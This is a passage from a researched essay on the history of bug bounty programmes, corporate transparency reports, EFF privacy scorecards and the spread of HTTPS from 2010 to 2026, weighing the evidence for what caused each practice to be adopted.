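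Moussouris has given other reasons for the change. In 2014, CRN reported, she told a security conference that Microsoft wanted to disrupt the black market. In 2024 she said that the rapid growth of Chrome, whose maker paid for bugs, had pushed Microsoft to think seriously about doing the same. All of these may have mattered, but the brokers' deadlines explain the timing best, because the leadership had set its condition about two years in advance. If so, Microsoft was mainly responding to outsiders who controlled when its flaws became public, and only secondarily imitating Google. However, the evidence for the condition is the testimony of Moussouris, who had won the argument for the change.

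### Fifty-two tests and one weekend

Facebook could compare a bounty with the usual alternative, penetration tests, in which a company commissions attacks on its own systems. In 2010 it paid for one every week. Rice told Duo that the 52 tests found about 80 flaws. He felt confident because the testers were finding fewer and fewer. Facebook then opened its bounty on a Friday, to coincide with the hacker conference DEF CON, and had about 300 confirmed flaws by Monday morning.

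Fifty-two professional tests had missed hundreds of flaws that outsiders could find or had already found. The Pentagon had a similar surprise with its 2016 bounty. In Decipher's *Drive It Like You Stole It*, a participant recalls that the department had commissioned many tests beforehand to avoid embarrassment, and had thought its systems were in good shape.

The comparison does not show that a bounty finds four times as many flaws as testing, or finds them more cheaply. Rice gives no costs and does not say how serious the flaws were. People had probably been saving up some of the 300, as Miller had with Safari, so one weekend may have collected years of work. The testers also went first, and if Facebook had opened the bounty in 2010, it would presumably have received many of their 80 as well. Rice's memory is also inexact, since he misdates Google's first bounty to 2011. He later co-founded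 a company that sells bounty services.

### HackerOne and Bugcrowd

A small company could not easily copy Google's bug bounty program. Casey Ellis, an Australian security entrepreneur, recalls asking customers around 2012 why they did not set up a web page and invite people to hack them. They said they did not trust hackers, could not hold a conversation with the entire internet, might not be able to fix everything, and did not know how to pay someone in Uzbekistan. He founded Bugcrowd in response.

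HackerOne grew out of a similar frustration. Three Dutch testers had found a flaw in each of 100 Silicon Valley technology companies and tried to report the flaws, with little success. Facebook hired them for some of its weekly tests, and they later founded HackerOne with Rice.

Both platforms provide a place to receive reports, staff who can reject false or duplicate ones, and a way to pay finders anywhere. Walshe and Simpson found in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* that HackerOne hosted basic programmes for free, charged a 5 percent fee on top of each reward, and charged extra for a managed service. This lowered the fixed cost that keeps small firms from adopting a programme. The number of new public programmes on HackerOne rose every year, from 11 in 2013–14 to 50 in 2018–19.

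Most of the growth was out of public view. Communications of the ACM reported in 2018 that HackerOne ran 1,000 programs and Bugcrowd 800, but a few months later Walshe and Simpson could find only 212 and 99 of them in public listings. Many firms therefore ran bounties that only invited hackers could see. Outsiders could not judge the terms of these bounties or notice if a company quietly ended one.

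Bug bounty platforms did not reduce the work of fixing flaws. Zoom used both major platforms but could not keep up with valid reports, even before its use surged in the pandemic. Moussouris, whose consulting firm worked there, says it took about ten weeks to reduce the backlog by 40 percent.

### Do bounties pay?

Google was pleased with its early results. In 2011 Evans told Lemos that the Chrome bounty had tripled the usual number of reports for many months. A second bounty, for Google's websites, opened in November 2010 and brought in five times the previous volume. Of the researchers who took part, 85 percent were reporting to Google for the first time. These are Google's own figures, and they don't measure how many of the reported flaws would have stayed open without the bounties.

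Finifter and co-authors (2013) studied three years of rewards for Chrome and Firefox, from 2010 to 2013. According to Walshe and Simpson's summary, Google spent $485 a day and Mozilla $658, or about $177,000 and $240,000 a year, and Google fixed three times as many flaws reported by outsiders. Finifter and co-authors concluded that paying outsiders was economical compared with hiring more researchers. Google's better results for less money suggest that a bounty's design matters as well as its budget. But the browsers' architecture also differed, so the rewards cannot explain the whole gap.

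Walshe and Simpson collected data on all 311 public programmes on the two platforms in December 2018 and January 2019, along with 5,832 individual HackerOne reports. The average HackerOne programme cost $230 a day (95 percent confidence interval $126 to $334), or about $84,000 a year. The company received about 156 valid reports a year, 13 of them critical, at roughly $540 per report. They estimated that an additional software engineer would cost $65,133 in the first year, so the average programme cost more than one engineer and less than two.

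The comparison is rough. It assumes an engineer on an average London salary, but a security specialist in California would cost far more, which favours the bounty. On the other hand, the bounty's cost seems to include only what companies paid out through HackerOne, not the staff who check and fix the flaws. Costs also varied widely around the average, from under $250 a day at many programmes to nearly $1 million a year at Oath, then the owner of Yahoo. Most importantly, nobody measured how many flaws the engineer would have found or prevented.

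Programmes that paid higher rewards did not receive many more reports. The average bounty explained only about 5 percent of the variation in reports between programmes. Raising a reward may still be worthwhile, because companies with well-defended software may have to pay more for the few flaws that remain. Walshe and Simpson also summarise Zhao and co-authors (2015), who found that programmes offering money attracted more hackers than those offering only thanks.

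HackerOne's top 100 users had submitted more than half of its reports (40,690 of nearly 72,000), and the top five alone had submitted almost 10 percent. A company that opens a bounty is therefore competing for the time of a small group of skilled people.

### The critics' case

Moussouris became one of the sharpest critics of bug bounties after bringing them to Microsoft. She criticizes the pay, the secrecy and what companies neglect once they have a bounty program. She now runs a consulting firm that helps companies improve their security, so she has a financial interest in the argument, but there is evidence for each complaint.

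On pay, she calls bounty hunting the worst job in the gig economy. An Uber driver gets paid for completing a trip, but a hacker who reports a flaw second gets nothing, however good the work. Google's 2010 rules already limited the reward to the first report. Duplicates are common. Amini remembers three researchers in different parts of the world reporting the same flaw at around the same time. A company would find it hard to pay for every duplicate, since friends could then share a flaw and each claim the reward. But the rule means that finders do a lot of checking for free.

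The second complaint is that the platforms typically require finders not to publish a flaw until the company has fixed it. Moussouris refuses to report through them for this reason. In 2017 Kevin Finisterre found that the drone maker DJI had exposed its customers' flight logs and passport images. DJI offered him $30,000 if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, and he turned it down. He said the company had also suggested that his access to its servers might have broken American computer-crime law. A finder who accepts such terms gives up the threat of publication, which is what made vendors respond to RFPolicy and to Project Zero. A bounty does not have to require silence. Google's 2010 rules paid finders who published after the fix, and Evans said that "money wasn't used to buy silence".

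The most serious complaint is that companies use bounties in place of their own security work. Moussouris calls this "bug bounty Botox", because a company fixes each reported flaw without asking why it keeps making the same mistake. Comparing a bounty with an engineer's salary encourages this by treating the two as substitutes. She thinks a bounty should catch only what a company's own staff have missed.

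Her example is Clubhouse, an audio app with 10 million users, $100 million in venture capital and five employees, which had a bounty program but no security team. She discovered that she could stay in a conversation unseen after appearing to leave it, and nobody could remove her. It took her several weeks to reach a person at the company, who told her to register on a bounty platform. She refused, and eventually dealt with the chief technology officer, who was handling security himself. After she published an account of the flaw, other people told her they had reported it too, some nearly a year earlier, and that Clubhouse had ignored them.

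## 2010–2017: transparency reports and civil-society scorecards

Transparency reports spread much faster than bug bounties, which companies adopted one by one as they learned that outsiders would find their flaws anyway. Only Google published a transparency report in 2010, but nearly 60 companies had done so by the end of 2015. Two crises sped up adoption, and both raised the fear that a government could obtain people's messages through the companies that stored them.

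### The attack on Google and the Snowden disclosures

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that attackers operating from China had broken into its network the month before and stolen intellectual property. At least twenty other large companies had also been targets. Google believed the attackers mainly wanted access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human-rights activists. The attackers got into two accounts, where they could see subject lines but not messages. Google also discovered that outsiders had regularly entered the accounts of dozens of other advocates of human rights in China, probably after stealing their passwords.

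Few users had lost anything, but anyone who kept mail that a government might want to read now had reason to worry. Google responded by switching on HTTPS for all Gmail users and announcing that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. Three months later it published its first figures on government demands. New America's *Case Study #3* says China played a key role in that decision. The link is plausible but indirect, because the attackers made no demands of Google and so would not have appeared in a count of legal demands. New America also says Google was motivated by a wish to reform the US law on when police can demand data from online services.

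In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. One was a secret court order that made Verizon hand over its customers' call records every day. Another described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained emails, chats and files from nine internet services, including those of Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple. According to one slide, the data came directly from the companies' servers, which the companies denied. In October newspapers reported that the agency, under a programme called MUSCULAR, tapped the fibre-optic links between the data centres of companies like Google and Yahoo. EFF's *Encrypt the Web Report* (2013) pointed out that this bypassed the companies' lawyers.

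PRISM made the companies look like partners in surveillance, and MUSCULAR showed that they were also its targets. Both gave customers a reason to leave, especially those outside the United States, whom American law hardly protected from the NSA. The companies struggled to defend themselves because they could not legally say how many secret orders they had received. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, presumed that the companies fought for permission to publish the numbers because the numbers were small compared with the amount of data they handled.

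### From one report to sixty

Google published its first transparency report in April 2010 and called it the "Government Requests tool", according to *History of Transparency Reports* by TSPA, an association for people who work in content moderation. It covered government demands for user data and content removal. That September, Google expanded it into a site called Transparency Report.

A typical report was a short set of counts. According to Common Dreams (2013), Twitter's report for the first half of 2013 listed 1,157 government requests for user data, 36 percent more than a year earlier. The United States made 78 percent of them, and about a fifth of the American requests were under seal, so Twitter could not tell the affected users.

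Sources disagree about how many companies had followed Google before the Snowden leaks. *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022) says that only two technology companies published reports in 2012, citing Access Now, a digital-rights group that has kept a list of reports since 2014. The 2025 version of Access Now's *Transparency Reporting Index* lists two companies with a first report before 2013, Google and Twitter. The 2021 version also listed Sonic.net, a Californian internet provider that began reporting in April 2012 and whose last figures are for 2016.

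*ICT sector transparency reports*, published by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) on 28 March 2013, lists Google, Twitter, Sonic.net, LinkedIn and Dropbox as companies that had reported by 2012, and Microsoft as the latest to join. Access Now dates Dropbox's first report to May 2013 and LinkedIn's to January 2014. Both dates must be too late, since IHRB had already listed both companies in March 2013 and discussed LinkedIn's figures (LinkedIn had received one request from India in six months and refused it). Five is therefore the better count for 2012. IHRB thought the smaller companies' reports had attracted less notice because their services were more specialised, which would also explain why later writers forgot them.

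Access Now dates Yahoo's first report to December 2017, but ACLU of Northern California's *Where Are They Now?* (2013) dates it to 17 June 2013, one day after Apple released figures that Access Now does count as a report. Yahoo's first figure was a single range with no breakdown. The Benton Institute's *The politics of tech transparency* dates Yahoo's and Facebook's first reports to September 2013, perhaps because it counted only fuller reports.

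The table below uses Access Now's dates, adds Sonic.net, and moves LinkedIn and Dropbox to 2012 and Yahoo to 2013.

| Year | Companies publishing a first report | Total so far | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 | 1 | Google |
| 2011 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 2012 | 4 | 5 | Twitter, LinkedIn, Dropbox |
| 2013 | 7 | 12 | Microsoft, Apple, Yahoo, Facebook |
| 2014 | 23 | 35 | Verizon, Comcast, AT&T, Vodafone |
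| 2015 | 23 | 58 | Amazon, Snapchat, Deutsche Telekom |
| 2016 | 5 | 63 | Airbnb, Telefónica |
| 2017 | 3 | 66 | cPanel, Liquid |

On the day PRISM became public, eight companies had published a transparency report. A year later, about 29 had, including the largest American phone and cable companies. Other counts roughly agree with the table. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Center Co-Chaired Project Sheds Light on Government Data Requests to Companies* (2015) put the number at around 60 in November 2015. Growth then nearly stopped, and Nextgov's *Tech Companies Are Quietly Phasing Out a Major Privacy Safeguard* (2019) found no household-name technology firm that had started since early 2016.

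TSPA puts the growth in 2013, the year of the disclosures, at 367 percent but cites no source. Access Now's dates, with Sonic.net included, show a rise from 3 companies to 10 that year, or 233 percent. The corrected dates show a rise from 5 to 12, or 140 percent. A rise from 3 to 14 would give 367 percent, so TSPA's figure may come from a count that started with the same three companies and added four more during 2013 than Access Now's did. With so few companies at the start, including or leaving out two firms changes the percentage greatly, so the figure is best ignored.

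So many companies seem to have started at once more because of a common shock than because of imitation. If they had mainly been copying one another, their reports should have looked alike, but according to Harvard Law School, companies "scrambled to rebuild lost trust" and their different approaches quickly fragmented the practice. There is also some evidence of imitation. New America describes a domino effect, in which each new report put pressure on the company's competitors, and notes that former Google employees at Twitter wanted to build on their old employer's work, as one would expect if a professional norm were spreading. Imitation may matter more among later and smaller adopters, since Reid and colleagues suggest that such companies use a report to show that they follow norms set by market leaders.

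The reports also grew in scope. In July 2015 the online marketplace Etsy became the first company to publish figures on how it enforced its own rules, and Twitter followed in February 2016. New America found no other companies doing so at the time.

### The fight over national security numbers

Before Snowden's leaks, companies could not publish how many secret court orders they received under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Soon after the PRISM story, the Justice Department allowed them to publish one total for government demands of every kind, in bands of a thousand. Yahoo's first figure, published in this form, was 12,000 to 13,000 demands between December 2012 and May 2013. Google and Twitter refused the offer because combining ordinary criminal warrants with secret surveillance orders would have made their reports less informative.

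Companies and civil-liberties groups then campaigned together for separate figures, and several companies petitioned the secret court. On 27 January 2014 the Justice Department settled with those companies. A company could now report either FISA orders and national security letters separately, in bands of 1,000, or a single national security total, in bands of 250. The FBI uses national security letters to demand customer records without a judge's approval. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s transparency report still pretty opaque* (2014) criticized what Google could publish under the deal. But the figures were new for the phone companies, and GigaLaw's *Tech Firms Disclosing More Data, Advocacy Group Says* (2014) noted that Verizon and AT&T were now giving broad ranges too.

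In June 2015 the USA FREEDOM Act put the arrangement into law and added two options.

| Width of band | What a company may report | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Separate counts for national security letters and for kinds of FISA order | Every six months |
| 500 | Separate counts, in fewer categories | Every six months |
| 250 | One total for all national security demands | Every six months |
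| 100 | One total for all national security demands | Once a year |

In each case the company may also give the number of accounts or other identifiers affected, in the same bands. The lowest band always starts at zero, so under the narrowest option a company that received no demands would publish the same range as one that received 99. Twitter wanted to give exact numbers and sued the government in late 2014. A federal judge let the case go ahead, as Engadget reported, but an appeals court ruled against Twitter in 2023.

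Apple, Facebook, Verizon, Comcast and AT&T had all published transparency reports by April 2014, more than a year before Congress voted on the Act, although *A Spotlight on Transparency* (2020) places the surge in reporting after it. New America gives a better account, in which the new permissions encouraged a practice that was already spreading. The Act, which companies had lobbied for, let them disclose what the government had kept secret but did not require them to report. Google said in its *Transparency Report* update for late 2013 that it was working with eight other companies on surveillance reform.

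In the same update, Google reported that requests in criminal cases had risen by about 120 percent since 2009 and that its number of users had also grown. Without a figure for user growth, readers could not tell from the rise in requests whether an average user was more likely to come under investigation.

### EFF's three scorecards

The digital-rights group EFF published its first *Who Has Your Back?* scorecard in 2011. The scorecard awarded stars to companies that told users about government demands, were open about how many they received, and defended users in court and in Congress. By 2014, it had six criteria, according to Internet News' *Is Privacy Improving in Post-Snowden Era?* (2014): requiring a warrant before handing over the content of messages, telling users about requests, publishing a transparency report, publishing guidelines for law enforcement, fighting for users' privacy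 in court, and publicly opposing mass surveillance.

Only Sonic.net and Twitter earned all six stars in 2013. A year later nine companies did, according to eWeek: Apple, CREDO Mobile, Dropbox, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Sonic, Twitter and Yahoo. Apple had earned one star in each of the three previous years.

EFF made its test harder in 2015. It combined warrants, transparency reports and law-enforcement guidelines into a single star for accepted best practice, and added questions such as whether a company told users how long it kept data they had deleted. Nine companies earned full marks in 2014, nine in 2015 and nine in 2017, but only CREDO Mobile, Dropbox and Sonic did so in all three years. Because the test had become harder, a fall in a company's score after 2014 does not mean that it had become worse at protecting its users.

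EFF published *Encrypt the Web* in November 2013, a few weeks after the MUSCULAR story. It asked the companies it already scored about five practices:

- using HTTPS on their websites by default
- instructing browsers to insist on HTTPS (a setting called HSTS)
- using forward secrecy, so that someone who steals a key later cannot decode old recordings
- encrypting email on its way to other providers (STARTTLS)
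- encrypting the links between their own data centres.

The number of companies with five out of five rose from four to eight of the 18 by April 2014, and EFF logged some of the changes as they happened. On 5 December Microsoft announced a plan to encrypt its data-centre links and introduce forward secrecy by the end of 2014. Twitter earned its fifth mark in March by starting to encrypt its outgoing email, and Yahoo reached five on 2 April. But EFF gave full credit for "concrete plans", so some companies earned marks for unfinished work, such as Facebook's and Microsoft's encryption of their data-centre links.

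The *Secure Messaging Scorecard* of November 2014 graded apps instead of companies. Its seven questions included whether the provider could read the messages, whether users could check who they were talking to, and whether outsiders had audited the code. WhatsApp scored two out of seven. Two weeks later, WhatsApp announced end-to-end encryption for its Android app, far too soon for the scorecard to have caused it.

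EFF later withdrew the scorecard. Security specialists had objected that ticking off separate features does not show whether an app is safe. In 2018 EFF explained that it would not replace the scorecard because people face different threats and no single ranking could suit them all. The specialists' objection applies less to *Who Has Your Back?*, where a star usually recorded a public promise that anyone could look up.

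### The first Ranking Digital Rights index

Ranking Digital Rights, a research project based at New America, published its first Corporate Accountability Index in November 2015. The researchers assessed eight internet companies and eight telecom companies from around the world on 31 questions about their commitment to human rights, their effect on free expression, and their handling of personal data. They graded only what companies disclosed about their policies, so a firm that protected its users without disclosing how would score badly. Each company could comment on its preliminary results.

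Google had the highest score, 65 out of 100, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and only six of the 16 companies reached 50. Transparency reports had by then become normal among large American firms, so a scorecard still based only on whether a company published one could no longer have distinguished between them.

Access Now then sent companies questions based on the index. Axiata, Kakao, Mail.Ru, MTN, Orange and Vodafone replied, some addressing these issues for the first time. Replying did not necessarily lead companies to change their practices. Vodafone, Kakao and Orange had published transparency reports before the index appeared. MTN published its first report five years after the index, and Access Now's current list of transparency reports includes none from Axiata or Mail.Ru.

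### Did the scorecards cause adoption?

New America says the influence of civil-society groups "cannot be overestimated" and calls *Who Has Your Back?* especially influential. New America housed Ranking Digital Rights, so it had an interest in that conclusion. EFF was more modest, saying in 2014 that the companies' changes were "likely a reaction" to a year of revelations about the NSA.

The dates support EFF's view. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Verizon and Yahoo were in the 2011 scorecard, but none published a transparency report in the next two years. Apple and Yahoo published figures within two weeks of the PRISM story. Companies that EFF had never scored also began reporting within a year of it, including the New Zealand auction site Trade Me in July 2013, the German email provider Posteo in May 2014 and Vodafone in June 2014.

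The criteria also tended to follow what leading companies already did. Google had been publishing figures on government demands for a year when EFF first gave a star for them, and the request to encrypt data-centre links was a response to the MUSCULAR documents. The scorecards could still be useful, because when one firm already meets a criterion, its rivals can see that they could meet it too, and a chart with a gap beside a company's name is easier for a journalist to use than a privacy policy.

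The scorecards' effect is harder to measure because EFF told companies about its findings before publishing them, which gave them a chance to improve. Amazon published its first transparency report in June 2015, days before that year's scorecard came out. It may have been hurrying to get the star, or it may have planned the date long before. If it did hurry, a comparison of companies' behaviour before and after the scorecard's publication would miss the effect. Snapchat is slightly better evidence that the scorecards worked. EFF gave it one star in 2014, and it published its first report on 2 April 2015. *Snapchat reveals data-sharing with U.S. government* (Griffith, 2015) called the report an exception for one of the least transparent companies. But such reports had become common by then, and Snapchat may have followed its peers.

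Verizon is a clearer example. EFF criticised it sharply in the 2017 scorecard, and Ballard and Parsons report that Verizon then promised to notify customers when someone demanded their data, unless the law forbade it. The promise came four years after Snowden's disclosures and concerned a specific policy that EFF had scored. The change was small, because Verizon had already been publishing transparency reports since 2014.

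The best evidence that scorecards led companies to publish more comes from Latin America, where EFF and local groups began scoring internet providers in Colombia, Mexico and Peru in 2015. None of those providers had published figures on government requests, even though the Snowden disclosures were two years old. By 2019 the larger global companies in the nine countries surveyed were publishing them, a change EFF attributes largely to local media attention. But these companies were multinationals such as Telefónica, which also had reasons to report in Europe. Separating the two causes would require knowing whether they published less about countries without scorecards.

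Public criticism often had no effect. The payments company Stripe had endorsed transparency reports in 2012. In a June 2018 post, EFF criticised it for not having one. Stripe promised a report "in the near future", but Nextgov found none 15 months later. PayPal, which EFF had criticised in the same post, did not answer Nextgov's questions.

The cases suggest that Snowden's disclosures determined when the large American companies started to report, and that scorecards affected some of the details they added later. Direct questions may have influenced companies as much as scorecard stars did. For example, the Canadian provider TekSavvy wrote its first report in 2014 as an open letter to its critics, including Christopher Parsons, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab.

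### What critics and defenders make of the reports

Parsons became an important critic of the practice he had helped to start in Canada. In a 2019 study of Canadian telecom companies, he warned that the reports can end up "coaching governments on how to compel information from firms", a remark quoted in *How transparent are transparency reports?* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2023). A report that explains which form the police need for each kind of data protects users from improper requests, but officials can also learn from it how to make proper ones. EFF had been awarding companies a star for publishing this kind of guidance.

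Ballard and Parsons later scored the reports of 13 telecom companies in Canada, Britain and the United States on 15 criteria. Only AT&T, Verizon and Telefónica gave all the details the researchers looked for about requests, such as how many customers each type of request affected. Only Rogers and TekSavvy said they would notify customers of a request and also gave them a way to follow it up. Shaw and Videotron, two Canadian companies, reported in bands of 0 to 100 because government guidelines allowed it, but they did not follow the rest of the guidelines. Bell Canada refused to publish a report and pointed to its privacy policy. Ballard and Parsons scored only disclosure and did not measure whether the better reports made any company or government behave better.

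Urman and Makhortykh did a similar comparison for online platforms. They checked 13 reports from ten companies, including Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and Reddit, against the 2021 version of the Santa Clara Principles.

Companies disclosed far more about government demands than about their own content moderation. Nearly every report gave the number of government demands by country, although only Google specified which part of the state had made them. Only Snapchat gave totals for its own content removals in the recommended form, by country and type of violation. No report fully met the recommendations on user appeals, and none gave the number of complaints from bots.

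The overall verdict, that no report fully met the principles, is a little too harsh. The principles set an ideal, and the assessment started with reports available in November 2021, when companies had had little time to adapt to the new version, although it also covered newer reports up to August 2022. On the other hand, the sample favours the industry because it left out platforms that published nothing, such as Telegram, Quora and WeChat. The imbalance is harder to dismiss. It fits what Reid and colleagues found, that most companies presented themselves as protectors of user data, because reporting government demands suits that image better than counting wrongly deleted posts.

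Defenders of transparency reports find them useful without claiming that the figures are complete. Gennie Gebhart of EFF told Nextgov that the reports were the only way to begin to see what governments were asking for. Peter Micek of Access Now argued that they help investors by showing that a company will not be surprised by what it has been handing over, and Jules Polonetsky of the Future of Privacy Forum said that they show employees what the company cares about. Jim Harper, who also supports the reports, admitted that the public finds them hard to interpret and expected them to fade without constant pressure.

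The case for transparency reports is strongest where someone used the figures. Microsoft's first report, in March 2013, led the chairman of Digital Rights Ireland to ask the country's justice minister to explain the Irish police's requests for user data. Nobody outside the government could have asked that question without the figures. The same report showed few requests to Skype from China, but IHRB could not tell whether the count included Skype's Chinese joint venture, which critics had accused of monitoring its users, or only requests sent to Skype's office in Luxembourg.

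## 2010–2026: HTTPS becomes the default

Outsiders can check whether a site uses HTTPS far more easily than they can check a transparency report. Netscape created HTTPS in 1994, and for about fifteen years most sites used it only for payments and passwords. By 2025 it protected 95 percent of the pages that Google's Chrome browser loaded on Windows. A few large services switched by choice, and many others followed because of decisions by Google, hosting companies and a new kind of certificate authority, the type of organisation that issues the certificates HTTPS requires.

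### Gmail, Firesheep and the large services

Gmail supported HTTPS from its launch, and in 2008 it added a setting that let users keep it on all the time. Silicon Republic's *Gmail goes HTTPS by default* (2010) reports that 37 academics asked Google in June 2009 to consider making HTTPS the default. Google replied that free, always-on HTTPS was "pretty unusual in the email business". On 12 January 2010 it turned the setting on for everyone.

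Google disclosed the attack from China on the same day, and New America's *Case Study #1* credits the attack with prompting Gmail's switch to HTTPS by default. But *Default https access for Gmail* (Schillace, 2010) does not mention the attack. Schillace wrote that Google had spent the previous few months weighing security against speed, because encryption could slow mail down. The break-in had happened only in December, so it may have influenced the date of the switch more than the decision itself. HTTPS would also have done little to stop intruders who got into Google's own network or stole passwords, since Gmail already encrypted its login page. Users could still opt out until March 2014, when Gmail made HTTPS compulsory (Lidzborski, 2014).

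Most other large services encrypted only the login page. After a user logs in, a site gives the browser a cookie, a short string that identifies the user, and the browser sends it back with every request. Without HTTPS, anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could copy the cookie and enter the account. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser that did this automatically. It listed the people nearby whose accounts it could open, and double-clicking a name opened the account. Senator Chuck Schumer demonstrated Firesheep at his local coffee shop.

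Facebook and Twitter both offered HTTPS as an option within five months of Firesheep's release, but took longer to make it the default. Twitter did so in February 2012. Facebook started with North American users in November 2012 and finished in July 2013, and Yahoo Mail followed in January 2014. These changes came about two, three and four years after Gmail's. New America says the Snowden disclosures of June 2013 forced all of Google's competitors to follow it. That fits Yahoo's timing, but Twitter had switched 16 months before the disclosures and Facebook had started seven months before.

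Cloudflare, a company whose servers stand between many websites and their visitors, turned on HTTPS for all the sites it served in September 2014. Site owners paid nothing and did not have to do anything. If a site had no certificate of its own, though, Cloudflare at first encrypted only the visitor's connection to Cloudflare and not the connection to the site's server, but the page still appeared secure to visitors.

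### Three levers for everyone else

Most websites belong to people no journalist or campaign group will ever criticise. These owners pay for encryption, but their visitors get most of the benefit. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* (Aertsen, 2016) attributes the slow spread of encryption to technical complexity and adverse economic incentives.

Google first encouraged HTTPS through its search engine, announcing on 6 August 2014 that using it would count in a site's favour in search results. Google called this "a very lightweight signal", but it gave site owners a reason to adopt HTTPS even if they did not care about encryption. Gupta (2017) writes in *The Market's Law of Privacy* that rapid uptake followed. His figures start in March 2015, seven months after the announcement, so they cannot show whether growth sped up.

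The second lever was Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, with backing from EFF, Mozilla and Google among others. Other authorities charged up to hundreds of dollars a year, and Gupta found one Symantec certificate at $1,499. Let's Encrypt charged nothing and let software do the work:

1. The site's owner runs a program such as Certbot on the web server, and the program requests a certificate for the site's address.
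2. Let's Encrypt sends back a challenge, such as a small file to place at a particular location on the site.
3. The program puts the file there and Let's Encrypt fetches it, which shows that the applicant controls the site.
4. The program sends the site's public key, and Let's Encrypt signs a certificate that ties the key to the address.
5. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires, originally every 90 days.

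The check proves that someone controls an address, but not that they are honest. By January 2017, Let's Encrypt had more than 20 million active certificates.

The third push toward HTTPS came from browser makers. In December 2014 Google's engineers proposed that browsers mark every unencrypted page as insecure. In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning users on unencrypted pages that asked for a password or card number, and in July 2018 Chrome put "Not secure" in the address bar of every unencrypted page. Browser makers also limited some new features, such as access to a user's location, to encrypted pages.

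Let's Encrypt lowered the cost of HTTPS, while Google's ranking signal and the browser labels put sites without it at a disadvantage. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) gives some evidence on the role of cost. An August 2017 scan of the million most popular websites, as ranked by the web-traffic company Alexa, found HTTPS on 60 percent of the top 10,000 but only 45 percent of the rest. Let's Encrypt had issued 17 percent of the certificates among the smaller sites and 4 percent among the top ones. Smaller sites that changed certificate authority moved to Let's Encrypt 29 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for top sites.

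The choice of hosting company also mattered. Among smaller sites, 81 percent of those on Cloudflare had working HTTPS, compared with 24 percent of those on GoDaddy, which charged extra for it on some plans, and 25 percent of those that ran their own servers. But owners who care about security may also be more likely to choose Cloudflare, so its policy may not explain the whole gap. The French host OVH also turned on HTTPS automatically for new sites, yet only 49 percent of its smaller sites had it. Mirian and colleagues found that a site's age and server software were of almost no use in predicting whether it used HTTPS.

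By one estimate, if the 20 largest hosts moved all their customers to HTTPS, the share of smaller sites using it would rise from under half to 69 percent. Persuading those 20 companies would therefore do more than a campaign aimed at hundreds of thousands of site owners.

### Asking before the connection

Chrome's label appeared only after the browser had made the unencrypted connection, which was a serious weakness. It never appeared when an unencrypted address immediately redirected the visitor to an encrypted one, even though an attacker could take over the connection at that moment. Users also often overlooked the label.

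In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users by default for permission before it opens an unencrypted connection to a public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*). Google had offered the setting as an option in 2022 and turned it on earlier in 2026 for the more than one billion users of Chrome's enhanced protection mode. Users can continue to the site or turn the setting off. Chrome asks about a site again only if the user has not visited it for at least two weeks.

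Before turning on Chrome's warnings about insecure sites for everyone, Google measured how often users would see them. According to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1 percent see three or more. Google describes Chrome as the first browser to enable this protection by default for all users, but Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision in your favor* (2025) had already listed the Tor, LibreWolf and Mullvad browsers as enforcing secure-only modes. Those browsers have far fewer users, so site owners could ignore them.

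### How much of the web was encrypted?

Published figures for HTTPS use between 2014 and 2016 range from 5 percent to just over 50 percent, mostly because they count different things. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, a 2017 paper by Felt, Barnes and colleagues at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, compared several measures. The table combines the paper's figures with those Gupta took from Google and Let's Encrypt.

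| Date | Measure | Share using HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bytes downloaded at one home internet provider | 13.8% |
| 2014 | Connections at the same provider | 44.3% |
| January 2014 | Web traffic on a Japanese backbone link | About 20% |
| March 2015 | Page loads in Chrome on Windows | 39% |
| December 2015 | Page loads in Firefox | 39.5% |
| April 2016 | Top million sites that send every visitor to HTTPS | 5% |
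| January 2017 | Page loads in Chrome on Windows | 52% |
| January 2017 | Web traffic on the Japanese link | About 40% |
| February 2017 | Top million sites that send every visitor to HTTPS | 10% |
| February 2017 | Top million sites that support HTTPS at all | 40% |

The first two rows describe the same customers in the same year. One possible reason for the gap is video, which takes up many bytes in few connections and may have stayed unencrypted longer. New America writes that HTTPS grew from 13 percent of web traffic in 2014 to over half by the end of 2016, but it doesn't name a measure. The first figure looks like a share of bytes and the second like a share of page loads. If so, part of the apparent jump comes from the change in measure.

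Even the HTTPS share of page loads depends on how people browse and what counts as a page load. Suppose someone searches on Google, which is encrypted, and reads nine unencrypted results. If she opens each result in a new tab, only one of her ten page loads is encrypted. If she reads them in a single tab and returns to Google each time, about half are. Some sites, such as Facebook, also update the visible page without loading a new one. When Felt and colleagues counted those updates as page loads, the HTTPS share in desktop Chrome was 20 percentage points higher. They recommend excluding the updates when judging changes in a browser, and using the top million sites to judge how many developers a change will affect.

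### A forecast from two points

The two Chrome figures for Windows are enough to draw an S-curve and see where it would have led. The simplest kind is the logistic curve, in which the share F after t years is

F = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here m is the time when the share reaches half, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The logarithm of the odds, ln(F / (1 − F)), goes up by k every year. It is ln(0.39 / 0.61) = −0.447 at 39 percent and 0.080 at 52 percent. The rise of 0.527 took 22 months, so k is about 0.288 a year. At 90 percent, the logarithm of the odds is ln 9 = 2.197. The curve therefore reaches 90 percent (2.197 − 0.080) / 0.288 = 7.4 years after January 2017, in spring 2024.

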